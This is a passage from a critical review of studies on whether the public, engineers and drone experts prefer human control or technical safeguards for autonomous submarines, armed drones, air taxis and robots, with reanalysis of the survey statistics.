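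Respondents also considered how many people would be nearby. One insisted on "a human in the loop" for the drone because it would carry bombs over places where people live. Another worried that the drone might attack "a party boat or something". The same reasoning led to the opposite choice for the submarine, since a mistake deep underwater would probably hurt nobody. This is a sensible way to decide how much supervision a machine needs if people are right about where it will operate.

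Many of the reasons people gave had nothing to do with accidents. Some wanted the emergency communication system because phones had failed during bushfires or reception is poor in remote Australia. They seem to have imagined a service for people on the ground. One respondent chose swarming drones to help in natural disasters. The war in Ukraine, then a year old, persuaded another that the military should prepare to lose its normal communications.

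Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had expected people to choose video recordings for the sake of accountability, but they report that respondents rarely mentioned it. The researchers therefore can't safely infer a person's values from the feature that person chose. This inference is even less safe for the submarine, because its sliders named a value as well as a feature. Some people may have moved the battery slider because "reliability" sounded good, without thinking much about what a battery does.

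### Whether the choices reveal two kinds of people

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue that respondents who added little or no human control to the submarine frequently bought batteries and sensors instead, because they believed these could prevent accidental harm to humans. But 92% of respondents added little or no human control, so if all of them count as technology-centred, the label covers almost everyone, including the many who bought some human control along with their sensors.

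The label fits the batteries-first cluster much better, but it does not explain that cluster's choices. The model grouped these people because they bought batteries and avoided human control, so calling them technology-centred only describes those choices again. An explanation needs separate evidence, and the opinions people gave beforehand provide some. Support for autonomous weapons was 65% in the batteries-first cluster and 33% in the human-control-first cluster, a gap far too large to be chance. It probably reflects a real difference in trust, although people who had just given their opinion may also have wanted their designs to match it.

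Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that, for the drone, the cluster of respondents who refused human control slightly preferred batteries to video, while the cluster who nearly always chose human control strongly preferred video to batteries. They infer that supporters of autonomy are technology-centred and that supporters of human control lean towards nontechnical measures in general.

The two clusters differ less than this suggests. Among people who refused human control, 42% chose video, compared with 38% of those who wanted human control. The clusters contain roughly 1,150 and 380 people, so this four-point gap has a standard error of about three points and could easily be due to chance. The gap in batteries, 45% against 29%, is too large to attribute to chance. But people who pay for human control have less money left for batteries, so they would buy fewer even if they liked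 them just as much.

A rough calculation shows how much the budget could explain. Adding up the percentages in the table, people who refused human control ticked 1.86 boxes each on average. People in the human-control cluster ticked 2.07, of which 0.99 went on human control, leaving 1.08 for everything else. If they had divided those remaining ticks in the same proportions as the people who refused human control, the share choosing batteries would have been

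0.45 × 1.08 / 1.86 ≈ 26%.

The actual share was 29%. On this estimate, supporters of human control were at least as keen on batteries as everyone else once they had paid for what they wanted most. The calculation shows that the lower figure for batteries is not evidence of a difference in taste, but it can't rule out a modest difference because it ignores the features' differing prices.

The same calculation gives more support to the researchers' view of video. It predicts that 24% of the human-control cluster would choose video, but 38% did, so these people may particularly like measures that let someone check the drone. But the calculation also predicts that 17% would choose the geographical restriction, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues class as technical, and 23% did. A general preference for sociotechnical measures would not explain that result, whereas a wish to limit what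 the drone can do and to find out what it has done would explain both.

The list of features may also have pushed people towards human control. Boshuijzen-van Burken points out in the primer that a designer's values are especially clear in thresholds, such as how many false alarms a system tolerates. Yet respondents could not raise the submarine's 99% threshold or buy a drone that hit its target more than 98% of the time. They could at least add sensors to the submarine, but the drone's technical features were a battery, a geographical restriction, a swarm mode and a clasp, none of which helps it to tell a barracks from a hospital. Someone who wanted the drone to recognise targets more accurately might therefore have paid for human assistance instead.

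The claim that people bought batteries and sensors to protect others has the weakest evidence. The reasons that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues quote for buying submarine batteries are mostly about finishing the mission and getting the vessel home. One person wanted more sensors "to avoid damage to the craft". Others wanted drone batteries to ensure "that a planned attack is not aborted" or to keep the drone flying during an invasion. A few respondents wanted a backup in case of failure, which could be about safety, but they did not mention anyone who might get hurt. By contrast, people who chose human assistance for the drone wrote about innocent victims.

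The researchers read hundreds of reasons and published only a small selection, so the rest may include better evidence for their claim. But the published quotations suggest that the two groups were often trying to solve different problems. Someone who buys a battery so that the submarine will complete its mission and someone who asks for an operator so that the drone won't kill civilians do not necessarily disagree about how to prevent accidents.

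Features can also change one another's value. Bahamonde-Birke and Mouter (2025), in *About positive and negative synergies of social projects*, propose a model for choices of this kind in which the value of a package is

*U* = Σ *u_k* + Σ *s_km* + *v*(*B* − Σ *c_k*) + *ε*.

Here *u_k* is the value of option *k* by itself, *s_km* is the value gained or lost by combining options *k* and *m*, *B* is the budget, *c_k* is the cost of option *k*, *v* is the value of each unit of money left over, and *ε* covers influences the model leaves out. Two options that do the same job have a negative *s_km*, as they did for the respondent who thought good sensors and batteries made an operator unnecessary. Someone who thinks an operator needs good sonar pictures would give a positive value to having both.

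In tests on one simulated and two real datasets, Bahamonde-Birke and Mouter found that leaving out the interactions made their model fit much worse and biased its estimates. Their tests did not include the Australian data, and cluster analysis works differently, so the same bias need not appear there. But the cluster formula given earlier has a related weakness. It multiplies the probabilities for separate features as though, within a cluster, buying one did not affect buying another, but under a tight budget it does. The model may then use extra clusters to account for combinations that people could not afford, so some divisions between clusters could reflect prices rather than values.

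### Comparing the submarine with the drone

More respondents added some human control to the mine-clearing submarine (68%) than to the drone that bombs people (28%), but their written reasons suggest that they wanted more control over the drone. The format of the survey probably explains the discrepancy. A slider let people add a small amount of control to the submarine, whereas for the drone they had to choose all or none. If human assistance for the drone resembles an operator's permission for every detonation, the fairer comparison is between 28% for the drone and 7% for the submarine, which fits the written reasons much better.

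Even that comparison is uncertain, because the tasks differed in several ways. Only one of the machines is designed to kill people, and the tasks also offered different features and different alternatives to spend the money on. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these differences led to people's choices, and they rely mainly on the written reasons when they compare the machines.

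Respondents' choices for the submarine only weakly predicted their choices for the drone. Of those who gave the submarine no human control, 23% chose human assistance for the drone, compared with about 30% of everyone else (inferred from the 28% figure for all respondents). The link should have been much stronger if people consistently favoured either technology or human control. Inattentive respondents may have weakened it, since about a quarter of those who gave the submarine no human control hardly moved any slider. Still, most people's demand for human control seems to depend more on the machine, or on how the survey presented it, than on a general attitude to technology. To separate the effect of the machine from that of its presentation, researchers would have to describe both machines in the same format and offer the same features for each.

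## What other experiments show about public preferences

The Australian survey described a drone that hit its intended target in 98% of cases but gave no figure for human crews. Respondents who chose human control may have expected people to make fewer mistakes than the drone, or they may have wanted a person to decide even if people made just as many. Only respondents whose sole concern is mistakes should give up human control once machines make fewer than people do. Researchers can separate the two motives by varying the error rates they give respondents and comparing the choices.

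### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied public preferences between remote-controlled and autonomous armed drones. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The commander has learnt of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either type of drone. A human pilot chooses the target of the remote-controlled drone, and a computer program chooses the target of the autonomous one. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents then said which drone the commander should use.

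The researchers randomly divided respondents into five groups of about 200. One group read nothing about how often each drone misidentified its targets. Two groups read that the risk of misidentification was the same for both drones, and one of these also read that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing. The fourth group read that the risk was modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone, and the fifth read that it was much higher.

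Among people who read nothing about the risk, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the remaining differences as odds ratios. If a share *p* of a group chooses the autonomous drone, the group's odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A share of 7% gives odds of about 0.075, so an odds ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 0.15, or a share of 13%. The table applies this calculation to the four groups that differed only in what they read about risk.

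| Risk of misidentifying targets | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | about 60% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 | about 65% |

The jump from 13% to about 60% is strong evidence that people care about mistakes. If most had valued human control very highly for its own sake, they would have kept the pilot despite a modest extra risk to civilians. But 87% chose the pilot when the risks were equal, so most people wanted a human for some reason other than the stated risk. They seem to place some value on having a pilot, though not much compared with civilian lives.

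Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage had no clear effect, since the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). If people were weighing lives against human control, more of them should have chosen the autonomous drone when its advantage was larger. The result fits better with a majority who choose whichever drone makes fewer mistakes and a minority of about a third who want the pilot regardless. Some of that minority may have objected to both drones, because anyone who answered "neither" then had to choose one.

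People also assume that autonomous drones are less accurate. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 300 other Americans to guess the risk of misidentification, they guessed about 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone rose by 3.6% for each percentage point by which someone's guess was more favourable to it. Closing the average gap of 18 points would therefore multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸ ≈ 1.9, which is close to the odds ratio of 2.0 between the group that read nothing and the group that read that the risks were equal.

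The researchers think that beliefs about accidents could be one of the main reasons for the aversion to autonomous weapons, but their figures suggest a smaller role. Telling people that the autonomous drone is no worse than the alternative raises the share who choose it from 7% to only about 13%. This increase loses statistical significance if the researchers either exclude people who could not recall the stated risk or weight the sample to match the population. Most people who chose the pilot without being given any figures mentioned mistakes when explaining their choice, but people can give a sensible reason that wasn't what decided their choice. However, some respondents may have doubted that the risks were equal, in which case the experiment understates how much beliefs about accuracy matter.

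### Responsibility and dignity

Promising that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no clear difference to the autonomous drone's popularity (odds ratio 1.2, *p* = 0.48), and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the comparison with more people. Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could fairly be blamed for a machine's mistakes, and if the public shared this worry, the promise should have made the drone more popular. Only 8 of the 216 people in the group that read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice.

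But the promise was a weak test because it covered a strike by either drone, so it may have reassured people about both. Another survey, of 1,037 Americans, provides better evidence. In that survey, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose that drone. They seem to accept the argument when a researcher presents it, but it doesn't seem to affect their choice.

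The researchers did not vary dignity in the experiment. A month later, they asked 836 of the original respondents three questions about it. One was about a machine that executes prisoners, another was whether "even terrorists should be treated with dignity", and the third was whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People who scored higher on dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but some correlation was inevitable because the third question nearly restates the choice between the two drones. There was no significant link among people who had read that the autonomous drone was more accurate.

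In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a pilot and being killed by a program, though 41% thought killing by the program was less ethical. Some people evidently object morally to machines that kill, but "dignity" probably doesn't describe their objection accurately.

### Beyond the United States

Americans' opinions about attacking terrorists might not match opinions in other countries or about other enemies. In February 2026 the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann announced the results of an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). They varied the risk of misidentification and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, while the enemy's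 identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear whether a small advantage in accuracy is enough for majority support everywhere, as it was in the American experiment.

Objections to autonomous killing are also widespread. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal tasks to lethal force with no human control. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

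The researchers also asked whether machines that kill without human control are morally unacceptable in principle. People who thought so were less likely to support fully autonomous lethal force, but this belief had little to do with their views on the other five uses. That fits what Australians wrote about wanting more control over the armed drone than over the submarine. The survey did not vary how often the machines erred, so it doesn't show that the opposition comes from principle rather than fear of mistakes. The question about whether machines may kill by themselves is also nearly the same as the question about whether people support machines that do so.

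Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was believing that AI is generally beneficial, followed by a hawkish attitude to foreign policy. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who see AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people were, if anything, slightly more supportive of it. The researchers suggest that some of these people regard a dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. If so, people who tell pollsters that AI is risky do not necessarily want more human control.

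### Whether people object to a machine without a mind

People may also want a human to decide because machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), tested this in nine studies with online respondents, mainly from the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, one group read about a person who makes a life-and-death decision and another read about a machine that makes the same decision. Both groups then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to decide. The table shows five of the studies, each with about 240 people before exclusions.

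| Decision | What happened | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies on the road | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for prisoners | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child died | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children died | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovered | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The gaps are large, from about 0.6 to 1.6 standard deviations. Another study of 485 people compared a failed missile strike with a successful one. Success made both the officer and the machine more acceptable but did not significantly change the gap between them.

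Bigman and Gray conclude that people object to machines making decisions for reasons beyond expecting them to decide badly. Their studies of good outcomes are weak evidence for this, because one successful operation is little indication of how often a machine succeeds, and a respondent might think the machine got lucky.

To test their own explanation, the researchers asked people how far the human or machine could think and feel. They then used mediation analysis, which divides the gap in acceptability into parts:

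total gap = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *c*.

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the differences between the machine's and the human's ratings for thinking and feeling, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the changes in acceptability that go with each rating, and *c* is the rest of the gap. In the first missile study, the total gap was 1.28 points. Differences in perceived thinking accounted for about 0.20 and in perceived feeling for 0.86. The remaining 0.22 was too small to distinguish from zero.

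The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned only who made the decision, not what people believed about the machine's mind. Someone who already disliked the machine may have rated its abilities low for that reason. The importance of thinking and feeling also varied by case. Feeling mattered most for the missile strike and thinking mattered most for parole, while feeling had no significant role in the successful surgery.

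In one study, Bigman and Gray tried to change people's beliefs about the machine's feelings. Some of the 240 participants heard the medical computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it deny having any in a flat voice. The expressive voice raised the computer's average rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional computer is unnerving, which would offset any gain in acceptability. The voice may also have changed beliefs too little to test their explanation, since participants in the other surgery studies rated the human doctor at about 4 for feeling. The evidence for that explanation therefore still rests on what people said about machines' minds.

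### Algorithm aversion and the value of a comparison

Stated success rates had a much larger effect. In another study, 201 people chose whether a doctor or a computer should decide on the child's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer. These results resemble those for the drones, even though the decision, sample and year were all different.

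Psychologists call the tendency to prefer a human's decisions to an algorithm's, even when the human does worse, "algorithm aversion". By that standard, 28% of the people in the surgery study were averse, as were 35% to 40% of those who read that the autonomous drone was more accurate. Many more people chose the human when both did equally well, but they gave up no accuracy by doing so.

"Algorithm aversion" explains little without a reason for the aversion. One possible reason, which Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka take from earlier psychological research, is that people forgive human errors more readily than mechanical ones. Another is that medical patients think an algorithm can't take account of their individual circumstances. Patients who think this are partly expecting the algorithm to make mistakes. Someone can believe that a doctor and a computer succeed equally often on average and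 still expect the doctor to do better with a particular child.

Success rates matter far less when people don't see a doctor and a computer side by side. Bigman and Gray repeated the surgery study with 482 people, who each read about only one of the two. All of them read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The doctor or computer in their version succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. The higher rate made no significant difference to acceptability. The computer with a 95% success rate scored lower (2.63) than the doctor with a 75% rate (2.94), but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

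The Australians who designed the drone also had no human hit rate to compare with the drone's. Raising the drone's hit rate to 99.9% would probably have had little effect on demand for human control unless the survey had also shown that a human crew did worse.

Bigman and Gray found that most people preferred a doctor who took a computer's advice but made the final decision. Of the 100 people asked, 64 chose this option, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

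The evidence for the four reasons differs a good deal in kind:

| Reason for wanting a human to decide | What researchers varied | Effect on choices or acceptability | Evidence from what people say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine makes more mistakes | Stated error or success rates | Large when people compare human and machine | Most people who chose the pilot without any figures mentioned it |
| Nobody would answer for the deaths | A promise that officers would | None detected | Many agree when asked, but few mention it unprompted |
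| Machines should not kill on principle | Nothing | Unknown | It goes with opposition to fully autonomous lethal force |
| The machine lacks a full mind | How emotional the machine sounded | None detected | It goes with lower acceptability |

These experiments give good support only to the first reason. They also show that most people prefer a human to a machine when both err equally often, but not why. The preference could come from principle, beliefs about minds, or doubt about the stated error rates.

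### A parachute or a remote pilot

These experiments all offered a choice between a human and a machine, but a buyer who wants to prevent accidents may have to choose between improving the machine and adding a human. The closest test of that choice involved air taxis, small aircraft that would carry passengers over cities. Ward (2020), in *Safety Systems, Culture, and Passengers' Willingness to Fly in Autonomous Air Taxis*, asked people in the United States and India whether they would fly in one with no pilot on board. Some read that the aircraft had an automatic parachute, a technology-centred measure. Others read that it had a system for a remote pilot, a sociotechnical measure. The rest read about both or neither.

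In their journal article *Safety systems, culture, and willingness to fly in autonomous air taxis*, Ward, Winter and colleagues (2021) reported that a parachute made Americans more willing to fly. It did not have this effect on Indians, who were more willing than Americans to fly in any case. The researchers suspected that the difference might come from how individualist or communal people were, but a second experiment did not support that idea.

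The remote pilot seems to have made little difference. Ward summarises the effects of nationality and the parachute but mentions no effect of the remote pilot, which would be a strange omission if that effect had been large. *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (Papenfuss, Stolz and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on air taxis, reports that people had similar intentions to use a remotely operated air taxi and an autonomous one. It cites the same study for this as for the popularity of parachutes, so the study is very probably Ward's. But "similar" is imprecise, and the remote pilot could still have had a modest effect in either direction.

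*Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2020) describes a NASA experiment that also did not find that people were keener to fly when humans had more control. Each of the 200 American participants received one of five descriptions of an air taxi pilot's job. The table shows how strongly each group intended to use the air taxi and how risky they thought it was, both on a scale from 1 to 100.

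| Who flies the air taxi | Intention to use it | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot on board | 56 | 45 |
| A pilot on the ground, entirely responsible for one aircraft | 47 | 53 |
| A pilot on the ground, with help from automation | 57 | 43 |
| An operator who watches many aircraft and can take over | 53 | 51 |
| Automation, with a manager who sends it updates | 49 | 54 |

The fewest people were willing to fly with a remote pilot who did everything without automation, and the most with one who had help from automation. The difference was 10 points, with a standard error of about 7.6 and only about 40 people in each group, so it may well be chance rather than a sign that people like a combination of human and machine. Chancey and Politowicz infer from a mediation analysis that distrust of the remote pilot made people less willing to fly. This inference has the same weakness as the analysis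 of machines' minds, because they randomly assigned the pilot's job but not how much people trusted the pilot.

Passengers seem to like having a pilot on board. Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, found that both an autopilot and a remote pilot put Indian and American participants off compared with an ordinary human pilot. Janotta and Hogreve (2024), in *Ready for take-off?*, had people take simulated flights in virtual reality, with or without a supervising pilot on board. Their results indicate that supervision helps people to trust the aircraft, especially people who dislike risk. They advise companies to explore remote supervision, but their experiments varied only whether a pilot was on board, where he or she would share the passengers' fate in a crash. The submarine and the armed drone have no crew, so anyone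 who approved their actions would be at a safe distance. The experiments on remote pilots are therefore a better guide to how people would regard control from a distance, and they give little sign that it reassures anyone.

### Willingness to fly and beliefs about safety

Willingness to fly depends partly on comfort, price and curiosity, so it differs from a judgement about which measure prevents more accidents. Papenfuss and colleagues put 30 people in an air-taxi simulator, sometimes with a flight attendant who could not fly the aircraft and so did nothing to prevent a crash. The passengers did not consider the attendant necessary, but having one could make them feel better, especially when the flight had to divert to another landing site. A company that measured only willingness to fly might mistake this comfort for a belief that the attendant made the flight safer.

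People's willingness to let a computer make decisions can also differ from their beliefs about how often it would succeed. People who read about a computer with a 95% success rate were no more willing to let it decide about surgery than those who read about one with a 75% rate. If asked which computer would save more children, the same people might well have chosen the one with the 95% rate.

None of these experiments asked people to compare the accidents that a parachute and a remote pilot would each prevent. Asking directly would still reveal only beliefs, and most people have little to base them on. Participants guessed, for example, that a remote-controlled drone has a 37% risk of misidentifying its target, while records of US drone strikes cited by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggest that about one in eight of the people killed were civilians. The two figures don't measure quite the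 same thing, but the guesses seem to reflect general unease about drones more than knowledge of how they perform. Knowing whether people are willing to fly can help a company fill seats, but a regulator choosing between a parachute and a remote pilot needs to know how often each would save someone, and passengers can't provide that information.

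## What engineers, other specialists and regulators favour

People often say that engineers prefer technical fixes. If so, they would tend to buy sensors and batteries where other people would ask for an operator or a rule. A good test would give engineers and non-engineers the same machine, options and budget. In the closest studies, researchers asked engineering students about an ethical problem or interviewed engineers about their work, and none included non-engineers for comparison.

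### Engineering students

In *An Analysis of Engineering Students' Responses to an AI Ethics Scenario*, Orchard and Radke surveyed 53 undergraduates, most of them in systems, biomedical or mechatronics engineering. The students imagined that they had trained a model to estimate people's ages from their faces for a final project. The model is right 95% of the time but does very badly on people with darker skin, and the students know they will get a high grade if they just report the 95%. Orchard and Radke asked how they would respond and which considerations mattered most and least to them, then sorted the answers by theme.

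Of the 53 students, 41 recognised the uneven accuracy as a problem, 15 discussed a way to improve the model and 9 raised an ethical issue, such as racial discrimination. Orchard and Radke conclude that students often see the technical side of the problem but rarely its wider implications. They may be right, but over 70% of the students discussed no way to improve the model, which would be surprising if engineers habitually favoured technical fixes.

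The sample is also too small to conclude much from the gap between 15 and 9. The 53 were volunteers, not a random sample of engineering students. Even if they had been a random sample, the share of engineering students who would discuss a fix could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%, and the share who would raise an ethical issue anywhere from 9% to 29%.

A bigger difficulty is that the questions did not ask students to suggest fixes or discuss ethics. Orchard and Radke accept that students who did not mention ethics may still have been aware of the ethical side, and some students dismissed the problem because it was only coursework. Raising an ethical issue is also different from favouring a sociotechnical measure. For example, a student who calls the model racist may want to fix it with more photographs, while another who never mentions race may think that nobody should use it.

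Some students' answers about work placements suggest that engineers might also stick to technical fixes because a junior engineer can often change the code but not the decision to sell the product. One student would "likely follow along to some extent" if a supervisor dismissed an ethical concern, and another thought that senior colleagues gave less weight to a student's objections.

First-year students seem to care about ethics but have trouble applying it. Ozdemir, McAlister and colleagues, in *I struggled with how to meaningfully factor ethics into a project optimizing, missiles*, studied a two-semester design course that repeatedly prompted students to think about the social side of their projects. They analysed surveys from students in the course, 451 of whom had agreed to take part, and written reflections from 304. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average value students placed on thinking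 about ethics was 4.20 before the course and 4.30 after, a difference that could be due to chance. The value they placed on considering social impacts rose from 4.32 to 4.46, a small increase that is probably real.

The reflections are less encouraging. One student understood why ethics mattered but thought that it "felt disconnected from the actual design steps we were taking". Another, asked about the ethical considerations behind a design, wrote only "Thought about driver/road safety". Ozdemir and colleagues consider this answer shallow, but road safety is what someone worried about accidental harm should think about. The answer doesn't show whether the student was thinking of better brakes or better-trained drivers.

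One researcher drew up a list of codes for analysing the reflections, two others independently applied it to 20 of them, and the team discussed the disagreements. The first researcher then coded the rest. Ozdemir and colleagues write that "many" students struggled but give no count. The whole team was closely involved in the course, and two of them taught it, so students had some reason to write what they thought their teachers wanted to read.

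Engineering students in a third study took an ethical objection much further. Chen, Nieusma and colleagues (2026), in *Design Students Framing and “Solving” Ethical Quandaries as “Engineering” Problems*, interviewed members of a nine-student team at the Colorado School of Mines. The students had come to believe that the outside sponsor of their final-year project was deceiving them and a committee that had to approve the project. They complained to the faculty, who cancelled it.

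The students presented their objection partly as an engineering matter. One told the faculty that working with the sponsor would be "highly inefficient". Another recalled that, when they broke with the sponsor, "We didn't talk about the morality necessarily of the project". Several complained that the sponsor wanted work that wasn't really engineering. Chen and colleagues infer that years of closed technical exercises had taught the students to see engineering as purely technical, and that this limited how they thought about their responsibilities.

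A simpler explanation is that the students used the argument most likely to succeed. Their faculty mentor had already told them that difficult clients are part of the real world, so a complaint about wasted effort may have seemed more promising than one about honesty. Chen and colleagues allow for this, writing that the students may have recast their concerns intentionally or unconsciously.

The students' actions also matter more here than how they described them. They wrote a memorandum of conditions for the sponsor to sign and brought in the head of the design programme, both sociotechnical steps even if the students talked about efficiency.

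Seven of the nine students volunteered for the study. The researchers who interviewed them and coded the transcripts by theme had also been involved with the cancelled project. One team's dispute can show that engineering students sometimes express a moral objection in technical language, but not how often, or whether law or nursing students would behave differently. The dispute was also about deception, so it is a poor guide to what these students would do about a machine that might hurt someone by accident.

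### Engineers who build robots

Working engineers are a better source of evidence, because they have had to make robots safe enough to sell. For *From complexity to commercial readiness*, Moe and Greenberg (2025) invited about 25 people and interviewed 16, all of whom had experience building robots that operate around humans. The interviewees had worked in industry for an average of 12 years.

The engineers discussed 12 robots. Five could not tell people from other obstacles, and another five recognised people but treated them all alike. Only two, both self-driving vehicles, could distinguish between kinds of people, such as children and adults.

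The engineers whose robots can't recognise people did not think they were neglecting safety. One explained that "to be safe, we just need to avoid all types of obstacles". A robot that stops for every obstacle will also stop for a person, as long as its sensors detect that something is there. This modest, technology-centred response wouldn't work for the minesweeping submarine, which has to approach some objects and blow them up, and so must distinguish them from divers.

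The engineers disagreed about whether robots should share space with people. Two who worked in warehousing preferred to keep them apart instead of improving the robots' ability to see people. One expected that "this industry will remove pedestrians from the logistics operating area", for performance as well as safety. The other suggested that people should pick individual items in one area while robots move whole cases in another. A fence can enforce that separation without anyone's attention, but somebody first has to reorganise the work. Without a fence, the workers have to keep to their own area.

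Engineers often had commercial reasons for keeping robots away from people. One said that a company that wants to release a robot without physically separating it from people must pass safety certifications, "which is expensive and hard". Keeping people away may be cheaper. Self-driving cars cannot be separated from people, and engineers in that field said they had to deal with people from the start.

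The interviews give some support to the common view of engineers. One engineer said that many people in the industry are ignorant of research on how humans and robots interact, and regard it as something that can "add a little polish at the end". Moe and Greenberg report that others shared this opinion. If this opinion is accurate, companies may not consider how people will behave around a robot until its design is hard to change.

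Both researchers took part in every interview. They coded the transcripts separately, agreed on a common list of codes and then coded everything again. They settled differences by discussion and didn't calculate how often they had agreed. This method is a reasonable way to find the range of opinions among roboticists, but it can't establish how common each opinion is. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, all 16 participants were men, and ten had worked in warehousing or logistics. The interviews also concentrated on how robots detect people, so participants were bound to talk a lot about sensors. Moe and Greenberg call their findings exploratory.

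### What the drone literature proposes

Publications also provide evidence of what specialists favour. *Drones for parcel and passenger transportation*, a review by Kellermann and colleagues, covers 111 publications from several disciplines that appeared between 2013 and March 2019. Of the 2,581 relevant quotations the reviewers extracted, 1,037 described potential problems, 737 proposed solutions, and the rest were about barriers and expected benefits.

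Physical safety accounted for 228 of the problems (22.0%), slightly fewer than legal (23.9%) or ethical problems (22.7%). But the reviewers put only 35 of the solutions (4.7%) in the category of safety and security. Vinogradov and Pollin (2021), in *Drone technology*, conclude from this contrast that safety is the least investigated issue and that drone technology lacks solutions for it. They also write that 22% of the papers describe safety as a problem, but the figure is a share of the quoted problems, and one paper could supply many of them.

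The conclusion doesn't follow, because the reviewers sorted problems largely by what might go wrong, but many of the solutions by the means of dealing with it, such as law or technology. A solution that makes drones safer could therefore be in almost any category. The table gives the number of solutions in each, with invented examples of safety measures that might belong there.

| Category of solution | Number | Share of all 737 | A safety measure that might belong there |
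|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 206 | 28% | A ban on flying over crowds |
| Technical | 199 | 27% | A parachute |
| Public acceptance | 103 | 14% | A telephone line for reporting dangerous flights |
| Planning and infrastructure | 60 | 8% | Routes that avoid schools |
| Economic | 45 | 6% | Cheaper insurance for careful operators |
| Safety and security | 35 | 5% | Any |
| Environmental | 22 | 3% | None obvious |

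The uncertainty this creates is very large. Suppose that a third of the legal, technical and planning solutions were also meant to prevent accidents. That would add 155 solutions to the 35, and the share that bears on safety would be

(35 + 155) / 737 ≈ 26%,

which is higher than safety's share of the problems. If none of them were, the share would stay at 4.7%. Someone would have to reread the quotations to find out which figure is closer. Even then, a count of proposals would not show whether any of them works, and one good solution may be worth more than fifty bad ones.

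The table shows that writers on drones proposed legal solutions about as often as technical ones. This balance may not reflect engineers' preferences, because the publications came from several disciplines, and lawyers and social scientists may have supplied many of the legal proposals. In Vinogradov and Pollin's experience, technical articles mostly criticise regulations as too restrictive and only sometimes discuss safety.

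Vinogradov and Pollin's own proposal shows how hard it is to place engineers on one side. They decided that safety needs more attention, so they recommend better systems for managing drone traffic and list the parts that experts in wireless communication, their field, could design, such as ways to track drones through mobile phone networks. That much fits the stereotype of engineers, but the traffic systems would also issue flight permissions and show citizens what drones are doing, and Vinogradov and Pollin want companies to involve the public while still developing the technology.

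### What drone experts think of public fears

Experts may recommend human involvement without believing that it prevents accidents. For *Trusting the Sky!*, Wang (2025) interviewed 25 people in Switzerland who work with drones in industry, public institutions or universities. They believed the public feared drones that fall from the sky, spy on people or gather in swarms, and were quick to add that they did not share these fears. One said of drones, "There is so much technology behind it and we trust it."

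The experts didn't claim that drones were free of risk. They thought that specialists see a crash as a chance to improve the technology, while the public takes it as proof that drones are unsafe. Both reactions can be sensible. A crash reveals a fault that engineers can correct, but it is also evidence about how many other faults remain undiscovered, particularly when drones have flown too little for anyone to know their accident rate.

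One expert said people fear a technology less when they know a human is involved, even if the human doesn't make it any safer. Another thought this was why airliners still have pilots on board to watch the autopilot, a job that someone on the ground could do. The experiments on air taxis partly support the first claim, since passengers liked having a pilot on board but there was little sign that a remote one reassured them. The second claim is much more doubtful, because pilots also handle emergencies that an autopilot can't.

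The experts were not always as calm about drones as they said. One admitted being frightened by drones whose operator was out of sight, and another became suspicious when a drone appeared during a hike and nobody could see who was flying it or why. These worries are reasonable, because if the operator is unknown, people on the ground can't ask for the drone to leave or complain about it afterwards.

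When Wang asked experts how to win public acceptance of drones, most of their suggestions were about people and institutions. They wanted rules that the authorities enforce, operators the public already trusts, such as the Swiss railways, and advance notice for residents under a flight path. Many also hoped people would get used to drones if the first ones they saw were carrying medicine or helping in emergencies. Wang criticises this strategy for treating public concerns as an obstacle to overcome, when they may be a guide to what drones should be allowed to do.

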